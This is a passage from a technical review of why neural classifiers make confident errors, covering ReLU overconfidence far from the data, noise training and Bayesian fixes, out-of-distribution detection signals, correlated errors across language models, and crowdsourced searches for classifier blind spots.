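then every class has a probability within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$. The proof follows directly from the formula. At that distance, two scores can differ by at most $\alpha e^{-\gamma r^2}$, which the condition makes no larger than $\log(1 + K\epsilon)$. With two classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$, a distance of about 2.5 is enough to bring both probabilities within 0.01 of one half. Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to find neural networks with a similar guarantee.

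### Inputs with a limited range

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying an image by 2,000 does not give a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because it requires unbounded inputs. They therefore tested how much they had to scale inputs before their classifiers became certain, and what happened when they forced the scaled inputs back into range.

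They trained one ReLU network each on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then generated 10,000 images of random noise and searched for the smallest multiplier that made the network 99.9% confident on each one. They clipped the multiplied images to the permitted range, setting every value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still received a confidence above 95%.

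| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Share above 95% confidence after projection | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The limited range gave almost no protection. With a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in a noise image exceed 1, so the projected image is mostly white with darker specks. Although such an image is valid, it shows no object, yet the CIFAR-10 network nearly always assigned it to one of its ten classes with over 95% confidence. This result comes from experiments on four networks and does not follow from the theorem. A camera would rarely take such a picture, so the finding matters most when someone is searching for inputs that score highly.

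Other inputs, such as elapsed time, have no natural limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) derives a corollary of the theorem for classifiers that predict a patient's condition from a brain scan and the time elapsed. The corollary describes the limit as that time goes to infinity, but the study finds that the limiting behaviour already appears at practical horizons, such as a few years beyond the observed visits.

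### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues also proposed two ways to lower confidence on images with no recognizable content. *Confidence enhancing data augmentation* (CEDA) adds noise images to the training data. Half of these are training images with their pixels shuffled, and half are randomly generated. CEDA blurs them all to give them some large-scale structure and stretches their contrast to the full range. The network learns to predict the labels of real images as usual. For noise images, the loss is the logarithm of the highest class probability, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable. In the experiments, half of each training batch was noise.

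CEDA lowers confidence on the noise images it samples, but the network can still be confident about images close to them. *Adversarial confidence enhanced training* (ACET) therefore searches near each noise image for the image that makes the network most confident. The search can change each pixel by up to 0.3 and takes 40 small steps, each in a direction that raises the network's confidence. The network then trains to be unconfident about the resulting image. The team tested the trained networks with a stronger search of 200 steps and called the images it produced adversarial noise.

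For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the mean confidence on each kind of image was:

| Images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

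With ten classes the lowest possible confidence is 0.1, so ACET came close to ideal on noise, even when an algorithm searched for noise that would produce high confidence. Test error was slightly lower than with normal training, at 8.44% against 8.87%. For the network trained on MNIST, ACET also reduced the highest confidence that a greyscale photograph was a particular digit, from 99.6% after normal training to 40.4%.

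On CIFAR-100 images, however, ACET left the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence unchanged at 0.764. These are ordinary small photographs of things outside the network's ten classes, such as sunflowers and bottles, so a confident answer is wrong. At a confidence threshold that 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 images pass, 71.5% of the CIFAR-100 images also pass after normal training, and 71.1% pass after ACET. On the network trained on house numbers, ACET cut the mean confidence for the same CIFAR-100 images from 0.730 to 0.414. Training on noise seems to help with images that look unlike the training data, and much less with images that resemble it, where confident errors have other causes.

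The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET, because they are still ReLU networks. With ACET, the median factor by which noise had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ on MNIST, but it stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. When the team projected the multiplied noise back into the range of real images, the house-number network was still more than 95% confident on 50.2% of the noise images. Its ACET training had included noise, but not noise with so many values at the maximum.

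Training on stand-ins for unfamiliar data has since become common. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) lists noise, corrupted images, mixtures of two classes and unrelated datasets among the usual stand-ins. All of these require the developer to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

### Uncertainty about the weights

The theorem assumes a single network with fixed weights. A *Bayesian neural network* instead uses a probability distribution over weights that fit the training data, and averages their predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that this keeps the confidence of a two-class ReLU network below 1, however far the input is from the training data.

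Their proof uses a standard approximation. Let $m$ be the average lead of one logit over the other and $v$ the variance of that lead when the weights vary. The confidence is then about

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}.$$

In the outermost region, $m$ grows in proportion to the distance. Small differences between the weights also have a larger effect at greater distances, so $v$ grows with the square of the distance, and $\sqrt{v}$, like $m$, grows in proportion to the distance. The numerator and denominator of $z$ therefore grow at the same rate, and $z$ approaches a constant.

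Putting a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution on just the last layer's weights is enough, which is what "just a bit" in the title refers to. Developers can do this to an already trained network, using the curvature of the training loss to set the distribution's width. Under the approximation, the two-class decision boundary doesn't move, so accuracy stays the same.

A limit below 1 can still be high. Suppose the slope of 2 in the fruit classifier is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1. The confidence that the melon is an apple then falls from almost 1 to 0.952, and it approaches 0.961 as objects get heavier. A firm with a threshold of 0.95 would still accept the answer.

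In practice the method often did better than that. Kristiadi and colleagues tested it on two-class problems, using noise images multiplied by 100. Ordinary networks had a mean confidence of 98.8% to 100% on these images, while networks with a distribution on the last layer's weights had 50.6% to 67.5%. They had no proof for more than two classes, but they also tested four networks with more classes, using noise multiplied by 2,000. Putting a distribution on the last layer lowered mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 5.9% on CIFAR-100. On MNIST it was still 99.9%, so changing the last layer alone is not always enough. A method that puts a distribution on the weights of all the layers, which takes more computation, lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%.

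Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig soon proposed a stronger version in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). They traced the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU units, each of which adds variance that grows only with the square of the distance. They added a random function that behaves like an infinite supply of ReLU units, with new ones switching on at every distance. Its variance grows with the cube of the distance, so the denominator of $z$ outgrows the numerator and $z$ falls to zero. They proved that the confidence then tends to $1/C$, the lowest possible value, for any number of classes $C$.

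In the fruit example, the added variance might be $x^3$. The confidence in "apple" would be:

| Weight | Fixed weights | Uncertain slope | Uncertain slope and added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 g | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.679 |
| 300 g | 0.993 | 0.913 | 0.783 |
| 1 kg | almost 1 | 0.952 | 0.714 |
| 10 kg | almost 1 | 0.960 | 0.578 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.961 | 0.5 |

The last column rises before it falls because the added variance is small near the data. Since their extension had little effect there, Kristiadi and colleagues also applied it to the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may be further from the familiar ones than it is in pixel space. They then measured the share of unfamiliar images that passed a threshold accepting 95% of familiar ones. Compared with an ordinary network, the share fell from 28.2% to 3.6% on MNIST, but only from 72.2% to 63.0% on CIFAR-100. These results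 come from tuning the extension on noise images, which also made calibration on ordinary data slightly worse.

Both proofs concern the approximate formula for confidence, not the exact average over all weights. The experiments mostly averaged over random draws of the weights instead, and their results suggest that the approximation is not misleading.

### Guarantees at a stated distance

A guarantee about the limit is of little use to a developer who needs to know whether it covers a particular input. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, gave a distance. Their method, *certified certain uncertainty* (CCU), trains two density models alongside the classifier. One estimates how common an input $x$ is among the training data, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and the other how common it is among unrelated images, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$. With $M$ classes,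 and equal weight on the two densities, the probability of class $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\, s_y(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)\, \frac{1}{M}}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

where $s_y(x)$ is the ordinary softmax probability. If an input is 99 times as common among unrelated images as among the training data, the softmax gets a weight of only 0.01. With ten classes the confidence is then at most 0.109, even if the softmax confidence is 1.

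Each density is a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps. Meinke and Hein require the bumps for unrelated images to be at least twice as wide as those for the training data. Wider bumps fade more slowly, so $p_{\text{out}}$ always dominates far from the training data. Because the bumps have explicit formulas, Meinke and Hein could calculate a distance beyond which no class has a probability above $(1 + \epsilon)/M$. They could also bound the confidence over a whole ball of inputs around a given point, which is impossible by testing individual images.

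They used these balls to test other methods. They computed the largest ball around each of 200 noise images in which CCU's confidence was guaranteed to stay below 1.1 times the minimum, or 11% for ten classes. An algorithm then searched each ball for the image where another method's confidence was highest. The search succeeded if this confidence was higher than the method's median confidence on genuine test images.

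The search succeeded every time, on all five datasets, against both an ordinary network and an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble's confidence was the average of its members' probabilities, which can be close to 1 only if the members agree. Where the search reached such values, disagreement within the ensemble would have given no warning either, so these were unflagged errors in the strict sense. Against ACET, the search succeeded at most 3.5% of the time on any dataset, but ACET has no guarantee.

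A test without a search can be misleading, as results for *outlier exposure* show. This method trains a network to be unconfident about a large collection of unrelated images. On CIFAR-10, the trained network had a 98.8% chance of giving a random genuine image higher confidence than a random noise image. When the noise images came from the search instead, the chance was zero.

The guarantee mattered much less on ordinary photographs. When the CIFAR-10 classifier was tested on telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, the same measure was 87.3% for an ordinary network, 94.2% for CCU and 95.3% for outlier exposure. CCU and outlier exposure both trained on the 80 Million Tiny Images collection as their unrelated images. The improvement seems to come from that training, because outlier exposure has no guarantee and did slightly better than CCU.

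### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Adding a "none of these" class and training it on unrelated images doesn't remove the problem in a ReLU network. Far enough along any ray, the new class's logit changes linearly, like the others. The logit with the largest slope eventually becomes the highest, and nothing ensures that it is the new class's.

Rashid and colleagues changed the formula for the extra class's logit. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's outputs, while the extra logit is a weighted sum of the squares of those outputs, with only positive weights. As the outputs grow, their squares grow faster, so the extra logit eventually exceeds the others. They prove that, for any network, no original class can reach a confidence of 1 in the limit. For ReLU networks, they also prove that, under a mild condition, the extra class has the highest probability for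 almost every input moved far enough away. Their method needs no averaging over weights, unlike the Bayesian methods, and no density model, unlike CCU.

The distance at which the extra class wins depends on its weights. In the fruit example, suppose the extra class gives both squared outputs a weight of 0.05 and has no constant term. It overtakes "apple" only at about two kilograms, so the classifier still labels the one-kilogram melon an apple, with a confidence of 0.99995. Larger weights would bring the crossing point closer, but might also lead the classifier to reject real apples. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so this balance depends on training.

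Rashid and colleagues tested their method on noise multiplied by 10,000 and noise moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. With the threshold set to accept 95% of genuine images, an ordinary network accepted at least 99.4% of this noise on every dataset, and theirs accepted none. A network with an ordinary "none of these" class was inconsistent, and on MNIST it accepted none of the multiplied noise but 99.9% of the noise moved in random directions.

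They also tried six more realistic sets of unfamiliar images, including other photographs and noise within the normal range. For the classifier trained on CIFAR-100, an ordinary network accepted 77.2% of these images on average, and theirs accepted 25.9%. A network with an ordinary "none of these" class accepted 27.5%, which differs from their result by well within the error margins. As with CCU, most of the gain on realistic images appears to come from training on unrelated images rather than from the guarantee about distant ones.

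## Why confident errors also occur on inputs that look familiar

Training on noise with ACET left the CIFAR-10 network as confident as before about CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble its training images. Distance from the training data can't explain errors on such inputs. The errors depend on which image features the network learned to use, and those features can also keep the usual warning signals low.

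### Shortcuts

Lakkaraju and colleagues give the simplest case, a hypothetical classifier trained on black dogs and pale cats. It labels a white dog as a cat because it learned to use colour alone. Researchers call this kind of rule a *shortcut*, meaning that it gives the right answer on the training data for a reason that fails elsewhere.

Suppose the classifier has two features, colour and nose, each worth +1 if it is typical of the training dogs and −1 if it is typical of the cats. The lead of "dog" over "cat" is a weighted sum of the two. One version gives colour a weight of 6 and the nose a weight of 1, and another gives each a weight of 3.5. A black dog has a lead of 7 in both versions, so both classify it as a dog with confidence 0.999. For a white dog, the first version's lead is −6 + 1 = −5, so it classifies the dog as a cat with confidence 0.993. The second version's lead is 0,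 so it gives each class a probability of 0.5.

Both versions fit the training photographs equally well, and testing their calibration on more black dogs and pale cats wouldn't distinguish them. The training procedure determines which one a developer gets, and colour has an advantage because a network can extract it almost directly from the pixels.

The first version misclassifies every white dog on a lawn, even though such a picture is an ordinary input. Lakkaraju and colleagues expect these errors to cluster, and their search algorithm relies on this assumption.

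### Feature collapse

An image classifier converts each picture into a list of numbers, called *features*, and its last layer computes the logits from them. A network that uses only colour gives a white dog and a white cat nearly the same features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls it *feature collapse* when a network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same features. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) notes that ignoring irrelevant features is also one of a classifier's strengths. For example, a network that has learned to ignore lighting can recognise cats in any light.

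This puts a limit on every warning signal that depends only on the features. Write $e(x)$ for the features of input $x$ and $g$ for whatever calculation turns them into a signal:

$$s(x) = g(e(x)), \qquad \text{so if } e(x) = e(x') \text{ then } s(x) = s(x').$$

If the white dog has exactly the same features as a white cat, $g$ gives both the same signal, however sophisticated $g$ is. In practice, features rarely match exactly, so it matters how much of the difference between the two animals the features preserve.

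Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that training on one narrow kind of image removes such differences. They divide an image's content into class features $x_y$, such as the shape of the cells on a microscope slide, and domain features $x_d$, which mark the picture as a slide in the first place. Their model of training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y),$$

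where $z$ is the network's representation of the image, $y$ is the label and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term charges for everything the representation keeps, and the second rewards what helps to predict the label. If every training image is a slide, keeping $x_d$ adds to the charge without improving the predictions. Yang and colleagues prove that the best representation which is still sufficient for the labels has $I(x_d; z) = 0$. Their example is a network that classes Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it has learned to ignore that he is purple.

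Real training only approximates this model, so their experiments carry more weight than the theorem. They took DinoV2, a network that other researchers had trained on a wide variety of images, and fine-tuned it on narrow collections such as satellite pictures, leaving out a third of the classes each time. They then measured how far the features of new images lay from the nearest training images, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Averaged over ten collections, the shares of unfamiliar images that passed were:

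| Features used to measure distance | Other kinds of image | Left-out classes of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| DinoV2 before fine-tuning | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DinoV2 after fine-tuning | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| Both, one after the other | 3.2% | 65.2% |

The first two rows use the same network design and the same kind of distance, but different features. Fine-tuning on satellite pictures, for instance, made the network worse at recognising that a handwritten digit is not a satellite picture, and somewhat better at noticing a new type of land. Using the original features as a first filter recovered most of the lost ability. But the combination still accepted about two thirds of the images from left-out classes, which are the unfamiliar inputs that look familiar.

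The collapse was far from complete. On the fine-tuned DinoV2, another distance measure let through only 18.5% of the other kinds of image, compared with 43.0% for softmax confidence, so the network must have kept some information about the domain that its softmax output doesn't show. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure mutual information directly, and that a detector can also fail by using the information it has poorly.

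### Adversarial examples

With feature collapse, two very different images have nearly the same features. An *adversarial example*, by contrast, is an image that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way chosen to change the logits a great deal.

Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a network's answer. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose these run from 0 to 1, and changing any one of them moves the lead of "dog" over "cat" in the network's scores at an average rate of 0.02 per unit. Changing a single number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, barely affects the answer. Changing all of them by that amount, each in the direction that favours "dog", moves the lead by about 11.8 if the rates stay constant. That is enough to turn a cat recognised with a confidence of 0.99 into a "dog"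 with a confidence of 0.999.

These attacks still work. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) tests defences for vision-language models, which match pictures with text. Its best method averaged 57.2% accuracy under attack. On unaltered images, its methods scored 64% to 67%, while earlier defences scored 49% to 56%. These figures count all errors, not only confident ones.

Altering the image does change its features, so discarded features can't explain such errors. But a signal based on distance can stay low if the altered cat's features land among those of real dogs. An attacker who knows which signals are in use can also search for a change that keeps them low, much as Meinke and Hein searched for and found noise images on which an ensemble of five networks was confident.

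Classifiers get some ordinary, unaltered photographs wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2019) collected such photographs in a test set called ImageNet-A. According to *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019), the set holds 7,500 images from 200 of ImageNet's classes. A standard classifier got each image wrong and gave the correct class a probability below 15%. These criteria don't require high confidence in a wrong class, so only some of these hard images are confident errors. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected several causes, including reliance on texture, colour and background.

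The background plays at least some part in these errors. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) located the object in each picture and then classified it with less of its surroundings, which raised accuracy significantly. This would happen if the classifiers had been using the background as a shortcut, but small objects in cluttered scenes are also harder to recognise for other reasons.

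Low scores on ImageNet-A are partly a result of how its images were chosen, but models that were not used in the selection also fail, which is more informative. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) examined 962 models and found that 801 had an accuracy below 30% on ImageNet-A. Many models with less than 80% accuracy on ImageNet itself scored close to zero on ImageNet-A, but above 80%, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose quickly. These counts predate the newest vision models, which may well score much higher.

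Selecting images because models fail on them also selects images with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected the labels of a similar benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, and compared the accuracy of 22 image-text models with the accuracy predicted by a line fitted to 67 ordinary classifiers. The image-text models averaged 3.7 points below the line with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with the corrected ones. On the half of the benchmark that comes from ImageNet, where people made all the corrections, they stayed below the line, but the gap shrank from 12.5 points to 8.4. Anyone who counts confident errors in a filtered test set should therefore check the labels first.

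### Four warning signals

Developers have four main signals that might catch these errors, and each measures something different:

| Signal | What it measures | Errors it can flag | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | The top class's lead over the others | Inputs near a decision boundary | Inputs deep in the wrong class's territory |
| Distance in feature space | How far the features lie from those of training examples | Inputs with unusual features | Inputs whose features match a known class |
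| Density from a generative model | How probable the whole input is, given the training data | Inputs with improbable patterns of pixels | Foreign inputs with simple or common patterns |
| Ensemble disagreement | How much several models' answers differ | Errors that only some members make | Errors that all the members make |

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) test all four as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. They argue that softmax confidence only compares the listed classes, so a cat-and-dog classifier may classify an aeroplane with high confidence if it happens to have a feature that separates dogs from cats.

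In tests of 14 image models trained on ImageNet, with each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed on average when the signal came from the logits. For photographs of striped textures, the methods did about as well as guessing. The signal also gives false alarms, because ImageNet photographs that show several objects get low confidence even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with unfamiliar ones, the familiar photograph had the higher confidence in only about 60% of random pairs.

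They found the same in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, where over 92% of the examples from two other datasets passed. One dataset, SNLI, uses the same three answers as the training data, so many of the model's confident answers may have been right. The other, QNLI, pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, so it is better evidence of misplaced confidence.

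An image that looks very foreign to a person may be harder for a classifier to reject than one that looks closer to the training data. At the 95% threshold, Yang and colleagues' classifier for slides of colon tissue accepted 3.3% of chest X-rays, 38.2% of handwritten digits and 96.1% of texture photographs.

### Distance in feature space

Distance should do better than confidence, because an input can be far from every known class even when one class is clearly the nearest. A common version is the *Mahalanobis distance*. For each class $c$ it takes the average $\mu_c$ of the training features, and it scores a new input by its distance to the nearest average:

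$$d(x) = \min_c\, (e(x) - \mu_c)\, \Sigma^{-1} (e(x) - \mu_c)^\top.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the training features vary, so a difference of a given size adds more to the distance in directions where the features vary little. If the features encode only colour, a white dog is a small distance from the average cat.

Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily, because nothing in training required the network to tell dogs from cats. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as less familiar than a training-class image 53.7% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

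Li and colleagues estimated how much any distance measure could achieve by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to separate the two, an advantage no real detector has. They attributed its remaining errors to features that don't distinguish the two kinds of image. Even for the largest network, a version of DinoV2 trained on internet-scale data, this error was over 5% on a hard set of images from outside ImageNet's classes. They call it irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

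Much of the remaining error arose because features usually have hundreds of dimensions, and only a few of them distinguish a given kind of unfamiliar image. For four ImageNet models, keeping only the most useful directions improved detection with the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. The features contained the information needed for detection, but a developer who didn't know which kind of unfamiliar image to expect had no way to pick it out.

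Training can reduce collapse by limiting how strongly the network compresses differences between inputs. In an example from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), the feature-space densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped without such a constraint but not with it. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* cautions that success at detecting foreign datasets may not carry over to inputs close to the training data, such as the white dog.

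### Density from a generative model

A generative model learns what the training images look like and needs no labels, so it has no incentive to discard whatever doesn't help with classification. A *normalising flow*, for example, converts each image $x$ into a point $f(x)$ of the same dimension by a reversible function, and computes the density of the image as

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|.$$

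Here $p_Z$ is a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and the second term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or shrinks space around the image. Because $f$ is reversible, the flow discards no information about the image, so this signal should work if lost features were the only obstacle.

Using a model's density to detect unfamiliar inputs fails on some very easy cases. Nalisnick and colleagues (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018) trained flows on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and found that the flows gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. For flows whose volume term is the same for every image, their analysis predicts this result whatever the model's parameters, provided the simple distribution that images are mapped to has a single peak of a standard kind, such as a Gaussian's. They suggest that the models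 capture low-level pixel statistics more than the content of the picture. According to *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), the effect is strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones.

In many dimensions, an input with high density is also not necessarily typical. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre. The log density there is about 1,536 higher than at a typical sample, yet samples almost never fall near it. A plain image that the flow maps towards the centre can therefore score higher than any real training image.

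Li and colleagues show that a better model of the data can even be a worse detector of unfamiliar inputs. In their example, each input is a single number. Familiar numbers come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the model of the familiar data has the correct mean, it gives an unfamiliar number a lower density than a familiar one about 86% of the time. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it a very poor description of the data but raises this figure to about 92%, because density then falls as the number increases. To detect unfamiliar inputs properly, a developer would need to compare the density for familiar inputs with the density for the unfamiliar inputs that will turn up, and the second is usually unknown.

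One repair is to compute density on the features of pretrained networks instead of on pixels, which matched the best current methods in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025). Another, from *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026), is to disturb an image more strongly the less it resembles stored familiar examples, and then measure its density. Familiar images then get higher density than unfamiliar ones, as expected. This happens even if the flow receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the comparison with stored examples. Both repairs rely on another measure of similarity for information about content. If that measure comes from learned features, it can again detect only the differences that those features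 preserve.

Theory doesn't rule out detection altogether. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) also concludes that perfect detection is impossible when the same input can come from either source, but gives algorithms for several cases in which detection can be learned. It suggests that practical methods may succeed because the benchmarks have properties that make detection easier. For example, photographs of house numbers are easy to tell from photographs of animals with the right features, but white dogs may be harder to detect.

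### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble can escape the limits of one network's features, because its members may have learned different ones. The usual calculation splits the total uncertainty into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\bigl(\mathbb{E}[p]\bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(p)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $p$ is one member's list of class probabilities, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the members, and $H$ is the entropy, which is zero when the answer is certain and $\log 2$ (0.693) for an even split between two classes. Suppose half the members classify by colour and call the white dog a cat with a confidence of 0.99, and half classify by nose and call it a dog with the same confidence. The averaged probabilities are 0.5 each, so the total entropy is 0.693. Each member's entropy is only 0.056, which leaves 0.637 for the epistemic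 part, a clear warning that the members disagree. If every member classifies by colour, they all make the same error with the same confidence, and the epistemic part is zero.

Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment, which varied only the last layer's weights on top of fixed features, more data made detection of unfamiliar inputs worse. The objection is weaker when the members of an ensemble can learn different features. A million more photographs of black dogs and pale cats would not show whether colour or nose matters, so an ensemble in which some members relied on colour and others on the nose would still disagree about white dogs. In practice, this depends on whether separately trained models learn different features or tend to take the same shortcut. The same question applies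 to ensembles of reward models.

### How often models make the same mistake

The largest body of evidence comes from language models, because many of them have answered the same multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often every pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
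|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after controlling for company and, on HuggingFace, also for architecture and size. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly stated connection.

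These shared errors also mislead anyone who uses one model to mark another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as right if the marking model had made the same mistake.

Shared errors also limit majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

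Some of this agreement comes from the questions themselves. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000 that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did. But in some cases the models agreed because the test itself was flawed. An attractive wrong option can also lead otherwise dissimilar models to the same answer. Multiple-choice answers also don't show how confident each model was.

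### When disagreement does flag confident errors

Comparing two models can reveal many errors even if they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the first model's mistakes. It then repeats 30% of the first model's mistakes and disagrees on the other 70%.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, applied this to free-form answers. They asked one language model the same question several times and measured how similar in meaning its answers were to each other and to other models' answers. They took the first similarity minus the second as the epistemic uncertainty. If a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, the similarity among its answers is 1 and it appears certain. The epistemic uncertainty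 is 0.6 if the average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.4, and zero if all the other models also say "Sydney".

The main tests used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks such as trivia questions, translation and summarising. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most self-consistent, the wrong ones had significantly higher epistemic uncertainty than the right ones. Comparison with the other models therefore helped identify many of these confident errors.

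Asking five models once each identified wrong answers better than asking one model repeatedly. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, uncertainty estimated from 20 Mistral answers was higher for the model's wrong answers than for its right ones 76% of the time. Using one answer from each of the five models raised this to 87% for Mistral, and from 71% to 84% for Google's Gemma model.

The method works only if the models differ enough from one another. Slightly altered copies of one model usually gave smaller gains than models from other developers. The models should also have similar ability, because a weak model's wrong answers make a strong model's right ones look uncertain. Most importantly, they must agree when they are right and disagree when they are wrong, which is most likely when a question has a single correct answer. On summaries, where many different answers are acceptable, epistemic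 uncertainty alone was only slightly better than guessing.

The gain was also small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers, but a misconception that all five models had learned from similar training text would also produce a small gain. They acknowledge that the signal can be too low when models have similar training data or architectures.

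Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, which suggests that disagreement between models could become a weaker signal as models improve. Hamidieh and colleagues' results on larger models are inconclusive. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, adding disagreement to self-consistency raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o, but only from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

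## How people and algorithms search for unknown unknowns

Comparing several models exposes the confident errors that they don't share. Finding the errors they all share takes someone who knows the right answers, and checking random cases wastes that person's time. In Attenberg and colleagues' hate-speech example, only one page in 20,000 is both hateful and missed by the classifier. (They give the classifier a "95% error rate", evidently a slip for 95% accuracy.) An inspector who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss must read about 60,000 pages, and more if each page needs several readers to get a reliable label. Confident misses are rarer still. Attenberg and colleagues warn that finding a single error may require checking millions of a capable model's confident predictions.

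There are two ways to do better. People can look for new inputs that fool the classifier, or an algorithm can choose which of the inputs already collected a person should check.

### Paying people to fool the classifier

Attenberg and colleagues used the first approach in a game called Beat the Machine. In the first version, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to submit web pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier. Trusted reviewers decided the correct label for each page. This took from a few minutes to a few hours, so players couldn't tell whether they were playing well.

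The second version showed players the classifier's answer immediately. They then looked for the easiest errors to find, which were harmless pages that the classifier called hateful. The firm could have found those by reading the pages the classifier had flagged. Some players also cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong about them. The team therefore split the game into two tasks, one for hateful pages that the classifier called harmless and one for the reverse. In the first task, the system could immediately reject any page that the classifier called hateful.

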